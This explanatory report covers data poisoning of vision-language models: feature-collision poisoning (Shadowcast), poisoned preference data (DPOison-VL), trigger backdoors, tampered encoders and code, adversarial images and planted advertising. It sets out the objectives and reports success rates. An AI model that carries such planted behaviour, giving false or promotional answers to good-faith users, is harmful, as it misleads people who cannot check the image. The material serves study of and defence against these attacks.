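# Data poisoning and deceptive outputs in vision-language models answering questions about images

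## How does a vision-language model answer questions about an image, and where can it be tampered with?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. For example, a user can photograph a contract, a skin rash or a dashboard and ask a question about it. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL all work this way, and anyone can download Qwen3-VL.

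Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way an attacker chose. The idea is older than VLMs. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace its first demonstration on deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images, causing an image classifier to misread the signs. Because a VLM writes sentences instead of picking one label from a fixed list, as a classifier does, its false answer can include an explanation and advice. Besides poisoning training data, an attacker can tamper with the ready-made parts from which developers build a VLM, the image a user submits, or the web pages a model searches before it replies.

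### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a driver photographs the check engine light on a dashboard and asks, "What does this warning light mean?" In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) put this question to VLMs they had poisoned. In an ordinary VLM, the photograph passes through three parts.

The vision encoder first divides the image into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers, called embeddings. A connector, usually a small neural network, then converts these embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. It often reduces their number too. The connector described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges each block of two by two neighbouring embeddings into one, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, compress 1,024 visual tokens per image tile to 256. (A token is the unit a language model works on, typically a piece of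 a word.) The language model then handles the image much as it handles text. In Qwen2.5-VL, the image embeddings go into the model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

The language model writes its reply one token at a time. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLMs, gives the standard formula. For an image I, a question x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

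p(reply | x, I) = p(y₁ | x, I) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, I) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, I) × …

Each token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. A reply that opens with "This is the low fuel warning" will therefore tend to continue with fluent text about petrol stations, because such text usually follows that opening.

The language model receives only what the encoder and connector pass on, not the pixels, so however capable it is, it depends on the much smaller encoder. In the largest InternVL3.5 model, the encoder has 5.5 billion of the 240.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In the larger model of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the encoder has 681 million parameters and the language model about a trillion.

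### Embeddings

An embedding is useful because of where it lies relative to other embeddings. Images that the model treats as similar have nearby embeddings. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the example here uses two invented numbers per embedding to show the principle.

| Picture | Embedding | Distance from the driver's photo |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's photo of a check engine light | (0.90, 0.20) | 0 |
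| A manual's picture of a check engine light | (0.80, 0.30) | 0.14 |
| An ordinary picture of a low fuel light | (0.20, 0.90) | 0.99 |
| A doctored picture of a low fuel light | (0.85, 0.25) | 0.07 |

The encoder correctly places the driver's photo close to the manual's picture and far from the ordinary fuel light. The picture in the last row shows a person only a fuel pump symbol, but someone has adjusted its pixels very slightly so that the encoder places it among the engine lights. Training makes the encoder's numerical measure of similarity usually match a person's judgment, but it doesn't guarantee a match for every image, and an attacker can search for the exceptions. Several of the attacks on VLMs exploit these exceptions.

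### Who supplies the training data

An encoder usually learns its embeddings through contrastive pretraining, which teaches it to match pictures with captions. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used encoder from Google DeepMind trained this way. Each training step takes about 32,000 images with their texts and pairs every image with every text, making roughly a billion combinations, nearly all of them mismatched. Training adjusts the embeddings until a simple classifier can separate the matching pairs from the rest. Photographs of engine lights end up with similar embeddings because similar words accompany them on the web.

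Those words come from people the developers don't know. SigLIP 2 learned from 10 billion web images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures. Keye-VL, a model from the video platform Kuaishou, learned from data that included public collections such as LAION and DataComp, and *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) calls the quality of such data "often unreliable".

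Few developers repeat this stage. Alibaba started Qwen3-VL's encoder from the published SigLIP 2 files, and Kuaishou started from the original SigLIP. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers usually load a pretrained encoder, but they make a new connector for each language model. Xiaomi, a recent exception, trained its own encoder together with a small language model and skipped the contrastive stage.

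The developer then joins the parts. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts together on about two trillion more. Other models write much of the text used at this stage. Kuaishou keeps a web caption if it scores well on an automatic test of how closely it matches the image, and uses models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new captions for many other images. Rewriting should remove a false caption that somebody planted, but it doesn't change the image, so a captioning model that misreads a doctored image will repeat the error in the new caption.

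In the next stage, visual instruction tuning, the model learns to answer questions. Each example consists of an image, an instruction and a response, and training raises the probability of the response given the image and instruction. This stage uses far less data than the one before it. Alibaba used about 1.2 million examples for Qwen3-VL, a third of them text only, which it selected and synthesised from open datasets and web resources. Public collections are also reused across models. The training mixture in *LoopVL* (2026) includes the 665,000-example set behind LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023. The questions and answers may come from different sources. For the model in *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the open-source community supplied millions of the questions and the developer's own stronger model generated the answers.

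Preference tuning comes after that. The model receives two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Wang and colleagues use its formula as one of three terms in their own. Kuaishou's preference data for Keye-VL came from several sources: 400,000 open-source samples, 90,000 text-only samples made in-house, 50,000 pairs reconstructed from existing datasets, 30,000 samples ranked by human annotators and 10,000 built around the model's weaknesses. More than two thirds of the data therefore came from outside the company. *DPOison-VL* (2026) treats preference data as a separate target for attack.

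Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Keye-VL's graders were large multimodal models. Xiaomi now puts most of its post-training effort into reinforcement learning and keeps instruction tuning short.

### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker who wants the driver to read "low fuel" can start by tampering with the training data. The crude method is mismatched-label poisoning, often called dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker contributes photographs of engine lights with text that calls them fuel lights. A reviewer can see that such a pair is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every image appears to match its text. The doctored picture in the table, with the text "a low fuel light", would pass inspection because a person also sees a fuel light. But the model learns to associate the words "low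 fuel" with a region of embeddings where engine lights lie, and the driver's untouched photograph falls in that region. Xu and colleagues built their attack on this principle.

This kind of poisoning affects ordinary inputs. A backdoor, however, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in the image, a phrase in the question, or both. Without the trigger the model answers as usual, so a developer who tests it on normal questions will notice nothing. Papers differ in how they use these terms. Fendley and colleagues describe a trigger as part of the simplest form of any poisoning attack, and treat attacks that don't change the user's input as a special case.

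Attackers can also tamper with a model through the parts developers download. Someone who publishes a compromised encoder or a complete model controls its whole training process. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and *BackdoorVLM* also distinguishes attackers who control training from those who can only add data. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, reports methods for planting backdoors in VLMs without the original training set. Because so many developers reuse the same few encoders, a single compromised one could reach many products. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, list this reuse among the weaknesses that make poisoning worse in multimodal systems.

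An attacker can also alter the image instead of the model. An adversarial image contains changes too slight for people to notice that cause the model to misinterpret it. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the image I, within a fixed size limit, that brings the model's answer to I + δ as close as possible to the answer the attacker wants. Researchers have misled deployed commercial systems in this way. An attacker has little opportunity to alter a photograph that a driver takes personally, although Jain and colleagues cite work on patterns that keep their effect in physical scenes. It is much easier to tamper with an image that comes from a web page, an advertisement or a stranger's message.

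Finally, the model may look things up. Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on examples of online image and text search and encouraged it to search when it encounters something unfamiliar, such as a dashboard symbol it might not recognize. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false material where such a search will find it. Even if nobody has tampered with the model or the photograph, the answer will be wrong if the model repeats that false material.

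These routes affect different people. Poisoned data or a compromised encoder affects everyone who uses the resulting model and asks about the subject the attacker chose. An adversarial image affects people who ask about that image, and a planted web page affects those whose questions lead the model to it.

### How researchers measure an attack

The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so it depends heavily on the size of the whole set. Fifty poisoned examples among the 3,500 clean ones that Xu and colleagues used make a poison rate of about 1.4 percent, but the same fifty among Qwen3-VL's 1.2 million instruction examples would make about 0.004 percent. The same low rate therefore means far more poisoned examples in a commercial training run than in a small experiment, so it helps to know the absolute number as well.

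The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Experimenters decide what counts as a success. For the warning light, Xu and colleagues required the reply to name the attacker's label without naming the true one. Longer, persuasive answers need a judge, so they used another language model for those. Researchers who study backdoors measure success with and without the trigger to check that the trigger makes a difference. They also check that the model still does well on standard tests, because an attacker wants the rest of its behaviour to look normal.

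### Manipulation and ordinary error

A hallucination is a false statement that a VLM makes without anyone having manipulated it, so it differs in cause from one that an attack induces. *DPOison-VL* lists hallucination among the well-documented failures of these models. Jain and colleagues sometimes use the word more broadly, to include false statements caused by attacks.

The cause of a wrong answer determines how to correct it. Retraining the model without the poisoned examples should undo data poisoning, and replacing a compromised encoder should remove a fault in the encoder. If the image is adversarial, a new photograph of the same object corrects the answer. Taking down the planted page or turning off search stops retrieval poisoning. A hallucination has no planted cause to remove. An in-between case occurs when a careless web author captions an engine light as a fuel light and a model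 learns the mistake. The training data is at fault, but this counts as ordinary error because nobody intended the result.

A poisoned answer and an ordinary mistake can be identical, which complicates both measurement and daily use. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the attacker wanted the model to describe children playing video games as doing something good for their physical health. LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already did so for about half of the test images, so an attack success rate on that task means little until one subtracts this baseline.

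### A victim who asks in good faith

Much of the public discussion of misbehaving chatbots concerns jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden material out of a model, such as instructions for causing harm. The user is the attacker and knows what the output is. A benign user asks an ordinary question in good faith and has no part in the attack. Jain and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which aim at prohibited content, from what they call integrity attacks, which make the model answer an innocent question wrongly in a reply that breaks no rule. Research attention is split fairly evenly between the two. Of 65 attack and vulnerability studies in their catalogue, 21 concern safety and jailbreaks, 20 concern integrity, and 11 concern poisoning and backdoors.

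Safeguards against jailbreaks do little for the driver. A filter for dangerous requests won't flag "What does this warning light mean?", and a filter for harmful replies won't flag "Your fuel is low", which is nearly always a harmless sentence but is false here. The driver will also have trouble catching the error, because they asked about a symbol they didn't recognize. A driver who believes the reply will fill the tank and keep driving with an engine fault.

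## How can a few doctored training images make a model misdescribe ordinary pictures?

The driver's warning light was a test case in *Shadowcast* (Xu et al., NeurIPS 2024), the first study of this kind of attack. Xu and colleagues mixed a few dozen doctored pictures into a training set of several thousand clean ones. The resulting model told people that a check engine light meant low fuel, even though nobody had tampered with the photographs or questions it received.

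The attack involves two concepts. Concept A is what the user's picture shows, here a check engine light. Concept B is what the attacker wants the model to report, here a low fuel light. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker has pictures of both and can add image-text pairs to the training data, but cannot control training or anything that happens afterwards. The poisoning is clean-label, which matters because developers usually choose instruction-tuning data more carefully than pretraining data.

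### Two pictures with nearly the same embedding

To make one poisoned example, the attacker takes an ordinary picture of A, called a, and an ordinary picture of B, called b. The attacker then looks for a doctored version of b, called b′, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖F(b′) − F(a)‖₂ subject to ‖b′ − b‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression is the straight-line distance between the embeddings F(b′) and F(a), where F is the vision encoder. The second is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture, and ε is the limit on that change. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3 percent of the range, so a person who looks at b′ still sees a fuel light.

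Researchers call this technique feature collision because two pictures that look different to a person end up with nearly the same embeddings, which are also called features. It comes from earlier work on image classifiers. The search can succeed because a photograph contains hundreds of thousands of colour values, and the attacker can change each one slightly in whichever direction brings the embedding closer to its target. Each change has little effect by itself, but together they can move the embedding a long way.

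The invented two-number embeddings of the dashboard pictures show the effect. The ordinary fuel light had the embedding (0.20, 0.90), and the manual's engine light had (0.80, 0.30). Before the attack, the distance between them is

√((0.20 − 0.80)² + (0.90 − 0.30)²) ≈ 0.85

The doctored fuel light has the embedding (0.85, 0.25), which reduces the distance to

√((0.85 − 0.80)² + (0.25 − 0.30)²) ≈ 0.07

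Now suppose that the rest of the model names a light by a very simple rule. It computes

score = second number − first number + c

and answers "low fuel" if the score is positive and "check engine" if it is negative. At first c is 0. The driver's photograph, at (0.90, 0.20), scores −0.70, so the model correctly answers "check engine". The doctored picture scores −0.60, so the model would call it an engine light too, but the text that comes with it describes a fuel light. Training treats this as a mistake and corrects it by raising c. Once c reaches 0.8, the doctored picture scores 0.20, and the model's answer agrees with the text. But the driver's photograph now scores 0.10, so the driver is told "low fuel" as well. The attacker never saw that photograph and worked only from the manual's picture.

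A real VLM has billions of adjustable numbers where this rule has one, so it can learn to misread engine lights without misreading everything else on the dashboard. The rule also shows that correctly described engine lights in the training set work against the attack, because each one would push c back down. If the set contains many of them, the poisoned pictures have to outweigh them, and if it contains none, nothing pushes c back down.

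The text paired with each picture has to fit what a person sees and name B clearly. A caption such as "a car's dashboard at night" would fit a picture of a fuel light, but the model would learn nothing about fuel from it. Xu and colleagues therefore had one model describe each picture of B and another rewrite the description to stress B. The resulting text is true of the picture. By contrast, a reviewer can often find poisoned examples in a text-only language model's training data just by reading them.

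### False names for people and warning lights

Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests on the version of LLaVA-1.5 with about seven billion parameters. They trained it further on 3,500 clean pictures with detailed descriptions, plus 5 to 200 poisoned pairs. This training adjusted the language model but left the vision encoder unchanged. Freezing the encoder is common in instruction tuning, and it helps the attacker because users' photographs later pass through the same encoder that the attacker used to make the doctored pictures.

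The researchers studied only four tasks because they had limited computing power. For each task, they collected about 200 pictures of each concept to make the poison, and another 200 pictures of A to test the trained model.

| What the picture shows (A) | Question to the model | What the attacker wants it to report (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Who is this person? | Joe Biden |
| A check engine light | What does this warning light mean? | A low fuel light |
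| A hamburger and fries | Is the food in the image healthy? | Healthy, nutritious food |
| Children playing video games | Is this activity good for physical health? | An activity that is good for physical health |

The first two tasks are label attacks, which aim to make the model give a wrong name. With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1 percent of the training set, the attack succeeded on more than 60 percent of the test pictures. With 50 pairs, it succeeded on more than 95 percent of the pictures of Trump and more than 80 percent of the engine lights, so at least 160 of the 200 drivers in such a test would have received the wrong advice.

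The poisoned model usually gave the false name inside an otherwise sensible reply. For one picture of Trump, it named Biden and then correctly described the suit and tie. For an engine light, it said the fuel was low and the car needed refuelling soon. One example dashboard displayed the word "CHECK" in orange. The clean model read the word, while the poisoned model mentioned the orange colour but called the sign a low fuel light.

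Xu and colleagues also ran the poisoned models on two standard tests: VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes. After light poisoning, LLaVA-1.5 scored about 56 on VizWiz and between 59 and 60 on GQA, about the same as the clean model, and heavier poisoning made little difference. Tests of general ability rarely cover the one narrow subject that the poison concerns, so a developer who relied on these scores would have no reason to suspect the model.

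The researchers repeated the four tasks on a second VLM, MiniGPT-v2, and reported success rates above 50 percent with 50 poisoned pairs.

### Persuasive answers

In the other two tasks, B is a judgment and an explanation instead of a name. Xu and colleagues call this a persuasion attack. For the food task, they took pictures of salads, fruit platters and similar meals, described them truthfully as rich in vitamins, fibre and protein, and altered the pictures so that the encoder placed them near pictures of hamburgers. The training data therefore contained no claims about hamburgers.

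When asked whether a meal of a hamburger and fries was healthy, the clean model said no, citing its calories, fats and sodium. A model trained with 100 poisoned pairs said the meal was healthy because it consisted of fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Another of its replies mentioned broccoli and "chicken or beef". The model was describing a different meal, as the mechanism would suggest, and someone looking at the hamburger and fries could see that there was no broccoli.

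The video game replies varied more. In one, the poisoned model described a girl playing with a toy, perhaps a toy car, and praised the exercise. In another, it correctly identified that the child was playing video games and argued that games improve hand-eye coordination and reflexes. The second reply is much closer to ordinary persuasion, because it describes the picture correctly but slants the judgment, so checking the picture again wouldn't reveal the problem.

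Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether each reply described the food as healthy or the activity as good for physical health. To check its judgments, they recruited 11 people, who filled in 18 surveys of 30 replies each, covering a clean model and models trained with 50 and 100 poisoned pairs. On the 270 replies for each task, the people and GPT-3.5-turbo agreed 99 percent of the time, so the scoring seems sound for what it measures.

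The video game results are hard to interpret because the clean model's baseline was about 50 percent. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack also works where a model does not consistently give one answer beforehand. The pictures may partly explain the baseline, because the researchers found them with search terms such as "child online" and "kids screen", and some may not clearly show a game. The food task is better evidence for persuasion, although all its "junk food" was hamburgers and fries.

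The 11 participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how coherent each reply was and how relevant it was to the picture. Poisoning did not lower the coherence ratings. It lowered relevance only slightly, and only in the food task, which is consistent with the replies about vegetables that weren't in the picture.

Xu and colleagues conclude that poisoned models can subtly shift what users believe, but the survey didn't test this. Participants learned from its title and introduction that they were evaluating poisoned models, and they saw the attacker's target in every question. They judged whether a reply was well written and fitted the picture. Nobody asked whether they believed it or compared their opinions of the food or the games before and after they read the replies.

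### Other encoders, questions and image formats

An attacker can't know how users will word their questions. Xu and colleagues tested three wordings for each task that had not appeared in training, and the attack remained effective with all of them. We would expect this if the error arises in the link between the picture and the concept, because the model would then mistake the light for another one however the driver asked about it.

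The attacker may also not know which encoder the developer uses. To test this, the researchers made poisoned pictures with the encoders of two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and added them to LLaVA-1.5's training data. The attack was weaker but generally still worked. Adding more poisoned pairs reliably raised its success rate, except in the food task with pictures made using MiniGPT-v2's encoder. Pictures made with LLaVA-1.5's encoder also worked on MiniGPT-v2, but less well than those made with MiniGPT-v2's own encoder.

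Earlier work on image recognition also found that a change that misleads one network often misleads others. A company that keeps its encoder secret may therefore still be vulnerable. But the experiment tested only open models of similar size and age, so it doesn't show how well the pictures would transfer to a commercial system's encoder.

The attack can also survive ordinary image processing, despite relying on such small changes. Many developers randomly resize and crop their training pictures so that the model learns to cope with different framing. When Xu and colleagues did this, the attack remained effective on all four tasks, and it became stronger when they prepared the poisoned pictures to account for the same resizing and cropping.

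JPEG compression was a greater obstacle because it discards fine detail, which makes up most of the attacker's changes. When the researchers compressed every training picture, the attack still worked on three of the four tasks but failed on the fourth. They then made new poisoned pictures designed to account for compression, and success rates improved on all four. A developer who compresses images for practical reasons might therefore stop an attacker who didn't expect it, but not necessarily one who did.

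### Larger datasets and newer models

The experiment resembles a small company or a hobbyist adapting a finished model with a few thousand examples. It is much less like training a commercial VLM from scratch, and it doesn't show whether 50 poisoned pairs would be enough in a far larger dataset. The poisoning was probably easy even in this setting, because the 3,500 clean pictures had general descriptions, so few of them are likely to have paired an engine light with its correct name.

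*BackdoorVLM*, an independent benchmark, got a very different result when it tested Shadowcast by trying to make models call a car a banana. The researchers added 200 poisoned pictures to 20,000 clean examples, a poison rate of about 1 percent. They used LLaVA-1.5, as Xu and colleagues had, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL, and they also froze the encoder. The attack succeeded in 0.0 percent of cases on both models. The swap itself was possible, since several attacks with a hidden trigger achieved it more than 60 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

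The benchmark's explanation is that Shadowcast suits swaps between similar things. All four original tasks were of this kind, replacing one politician, dashboard light, meal or children's activity with another. Bananas and cars have little in common, and surroundings such as a road and a traffic light give the model many other clues that the object isn't a fruit.

The clean data could also explain the result. Cars are common in the everyday photographs the benchmark used. For this swap, the benchmark also keeps correctly described pictures of cars in the training set, so that an attack with a trigger affects only pictures that contain the trigger. Shadowcast has no trigger and needs the model to misread cars in general. If those pictures were also used in the Shadowcast test, each one worked against the poison, like the correctly labelled engine lights in the simple rule above. The benchmark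 didn't try any of the original swaps in its larger dataset, so its result can't distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that the high success rates of 2024 don't carry over to every pair of concepts an attacker might choose.

Newer models also differ in ways that could affect the attack. An encoder that changes during training, as Qwen3-VL's did, may move the doctored pictures away from where the attacker placed them, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this. Some newer models also decline to identify people, which would block an attack meant to make them confuse two politicians. In *DPOison-VL*, InternVL3.5-8B at first didn't name Biden correctly in any of the test pictures, which the researchers attributed mainly to such refusals.

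The persuasion attack has held up better. *DPOison-VL* repeated the food task on current models, but it poisoned the preference data instead. It also doctored the pictures by a different method, because feature collision worked poorly in that setting. When 2 percent of the pairs were poisoned (about 250), Qwen3-VL-2B called junk food healthy in 97 percent of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 87 percent and InternVL3.5-8B in 48.5 percent. At 5 percent, the figures rose to 97.5, 98 and 73.5 percent.

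The researchers also tested the models on pictures of healthy food, the concept from which they had made the poison, and found at least 95 percent of the answers correct. This is weak evidence in the food task because the right answer for a salad is also "healthy", so a model that called every meal healthy would pass. Still, the experiment shows that doctored pictures with accurate text can reverse a current model's judgment about ordinary photographs. Xu and colleagues' own version of the attack remains untested on current models with the kinds of swap they designed it for.

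### Planted slant and advertising

Making a model praise hamburgers already resembles marketing, and a seller could use the same method to promote a brand. Researchers have used poisoned data to plant advertising in text-only models and image generators. The VLM experiments closest to advertising either use methods other than data poisoning or need a trigger.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes an attack on a text-only model through its instruction-tuning data. The attacker tries to make the model promote the products of an invented company called Gibble in its replies to users. The slant then passes to a second model trained on the first one's answers. The researchers used the same approach to plant slanted narratives and phishing links. VLM developers also train on text written by other models, so a similar chain is conceivable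 for answers about images, but this experiment didn't include images.

The poisoned examples don't have to be about the same subject as the conversations where the advertisement will appear. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) targeted a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model learned to recommend NordVPN, a commercial internet privacy service, from poisoned examples about organic chemistry. A reviewer who checked only the examples about internet privacy would have missed them.

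Image generators turn text into pictures, the reverse of what a VLM does. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a company that blends its logo into objects in a set of attractive pictures and shares the set online. Someone trains a generator on these pictures, asks for "a photo of a backpack on a sunny hill" and gets a backpack with the logo. The request contains no trigger, and the user may think the logo is an ordinary part of the design. If people share such pictures, the advertisement spreads further.

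One test in *BackdoorVLM* comes close to covert advertising. The model answers the question correctly and then adds a sentence chosen by the attacker. The researchers used an obvious dummy sentence instead of a real promotion, and both models added it almost every time the question contained a trigger phrase. But an ordinary user would see the advertisement only if their question happened to contain that phrase.

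An attacker who publishes a tampered model can choose a trigger that people are likely to use. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, left the training data unchanged and hid a small piece of extra logic in the program code that comes with a downloadable model. When a chosen word appears in the question, this logic adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal calculations. To find the list, the attacker runs one set of prompts with the desired slant and another without it, averages the model's internal values for each set, and takes the difference. Adding this difference pushes any answer toward the desired slant.

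One effect that Briglia and colleagues planted made the model promote a brand when classifying a picture. Without the trigger word, the added numbers are zero and the model behaves normally. An attacker who wanted to reach ordinary users could choose a trigger word tied to a topic, so that the advertisement appears whenever someone raises that topic.

An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and put the advertisement in a picture. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, imagine a user who finds an attractive photograph of a landmark online, not knowing it has been altered, and asks a VLM where it is. The model answers correctly and the conversation moves on, but the picture stays in the conversation, so the model continues to process it with every new question. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop,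 as the attacker intended. Other altered pictures made the model recommend a particular phone, car or political party.

The attack worked on three open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and could still work after more than 25 unrelated exchanges. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success only if the promoted item appeared when the user asked about the topic and hadn't appeared in any earlier answer. The car in their test, an "Apple iCar", doesn't exist, so the models can't simply have been repeating a popular recommendation. Like *Shadowcast*, the study measured what the models wrote, not whether anybody would have bought the stock or voted for the party.

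None of these experiments tests whether training on poisoned pictures can make a VLM promote a brand when someone asks an ordinary question about an unaltered photograph. The food task in *Shadowcast* comes closest, with a type of food in place of a brand. Planted advertising could be especially hard to spot in training data because product photographs on the web often come with enthusiastic descriptions, and a reviewer would have little reason to suspect that someone had planted one of them to influence a model.

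## Can false answers be planted at other stages of training, or tied to a hidden trigger?

Xu and colleagues put doctored pictures into instruction-tuning data, and the false answers then appeared whenever a picture showed the attacker's subject. An attacker can also poison the preference data that many developers add later, or tamper with the vision encoder that developers download before training starts. Attackers can make the false answer depend on a hidden trigger, too.

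### Correct preferences that teach a false answer

Preference tuning teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. For the better answer y⁺ and the worse answer y⁻, it calculates

m = log [p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)]

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer and p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. Training increases m, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one than it was at the start.

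*DPOison-VL* describes how an attacker can make a model call red lights green by using training examples that pair a photograph of a green traffic light with the question "What color is the traffic light?" and rank the answer "green" above "red". The attacker alters only the photograph, within the same limit of 8 out of 255 that Xu and colleagues used. A reviewer sees a green light and agrees that "green" is the better answer.

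Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a particular direction. The attacker works out which direction would make the model prefer "green" for ordinary photographs of red lights, then adjusts the pixels of the green-light photograph until training on it pushes the parameters in nearly that direction. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how closely they match, and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

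For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and moving them along (1, 0) would make it call red lights green. Training on the original photograph moves them along (0.1, 1.0), which has a cosine of 0.10 with that direction and hardly affects the model's answers about red lights. After the attacker alters the photograph, training on it moves them along (0.9, 0.4), and the cosine rises to 0.91. The example still trains the model to prefer "green" to "red", but that preference now carries over to pictures of red lights.

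Feature collision, the technique behind *Shadowcast*, gives two pictures similar embeddings and relies on training to turn that similarity into false answers. The newer attack directly targets how training changes the model. This requires a copy of the model the developer starts from, which is easy to get if that model is open.

The researchers mixed the poison into 12,283 clean preference pairs, so a poison rate of 5 percent means about 610 pairs. For each task, they tested the trained model on 200 unaltered photographs that they hadn't used to make the poison. These are the success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B, the two-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's model:

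| Method | Trump named as Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5% poison) | Red light called green (2% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Swapped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

For the swapped preferences, the attacker took unaltered photographs of red lights and marked "green" as the better answer, which a reviewer could catch. The hidden version was about as effective, so checking that every preference is correct wouldn't have protected the model. A language model judged the replies, and the researchers' own grading came within three percentage points of its results on every task.

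They also tested the model on pictures from the category they had used to make the poison, such as green lights, and it answered at least 86 percent of these correctly. As in the food task, this check is weak because the correct answer is also the one the attacker wanted. Scores on VizWiz and GQA hardly changed, which is better evidence that the poison left the model's general abilities intact.

The attack didn't depend on the exact wording of the question. Three different wordings of the question about Trump changed the success rate by at most 8.5 percentage points. At a poison rate of 8 percent, the attack was still effective after five passes through the data, although success on the car task declined somewhat after the second.

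The effect of model size on vulnerability varied by task. Qwen3-VL-2B was easier to attack than Qwen3-VL-8B on the traffic-light task but harder to attack on the car task. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will be less vulnerable.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without the developer's starting model. The researchers reused pictures made for Qwen3-VL-2B to poison three other models. The poisoned models called red lights green in 42 percent of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, 41 percent for InternVL3.5-8B and 59 percent for InternVL3.5-1B. On the other two tasks, the attack succeeded in 12.5 to 20.5 percent of cases. Training on the same preference pairs with unaltered pictures produced the false answer in at most 0.5 percent of cases, so the hidden changes caused nearly all of the effect, even in a different family of models.

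### Why older results don't carry over neatly

The Trump task used the same pictures as *Shadowcast*. In 2024, feature collision made LLaVA-1.5 give the wrong name for more than 95 percent of them, compared with 12.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-2B in this study. Both the model and the training stage had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which weakened the attack. The researchers suspect the stage, because feature collision was invented for simple labels, while preference tuning depends on finer differences between answers.

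Even on a single model, an attack's success can depend on which pictures are used to prepare the poison. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried to use Shadowcast to make LLaVA-1.5 describe other pictures as a cat on a rug. When they prepared the poison with pictures of one breed of dog, the attack succeeded on 86 percent of new pictures of that breed. With randomly chosen pictures, it succeeded on 3.4 percent of everyday photographs. Shadowcast needs one consistent subject to misdescribe, so it suits an attacker interested in engine lights but not one who wants to control answers about any picture.

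However, a current model that resists an old technique may still be vulnerable to others. A method designed for preference tuning reached 98 percent where feature collision reached 2.2 percent.

### How training ties an answer to a trigger

The attacks on preference data work on ordinary pictures, whereas a backdoor needs its trigger. *Phantasia* (2026) expresses this formally:

f(x, q) = s

f(G(x, τ), q) = s*

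Here f is the model, x the picture and q the question. G adds the trigger τ to the picture. The normal reply is s, and s* contains what the attacker wants the model to write.

The attacker usually creates this behaviour by adding training examples that pair the trigger with a false answer. The rest of the training set has similar pictures with correct answers and no trigger, so the model can fit both groups only by using the trigger to tell them apart.

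Correctly described pictures therefore help this attack, whereas they work against feature collision.

Early backdoors for VLMs added fixed text to an otherwise sensible reply. Lyu describes two, TrojVLM and VLOOD. In TrojVLM, the attacker changed particular pixels of a picture, and the model included a predetermined phrase in its description. According to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model still understood the rest of the picture. VLOOD worked even when the attacker's training pictures came from a different kind of source than the model's own data.

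A common test phrase was "bad model with backdoor injection", which nobody would mistake for part of a real answer. These experiments showed that a model could learn to link a trigger to a text without being ruined, but they provide little evidence about deception. The poisoned captions were also easy to spot, and the attacker had to choose the text before training. Two attacks from 2026 each remove one of these two limits.

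### Backdoors with matching captions

The simple way to make a model describe people as dogs when a trigger is present is to add the trigger to photographs of people and write captions about dogs, but a reviewer would notice the mismatch. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) alters only the pictures and leaves every caption unchanged.

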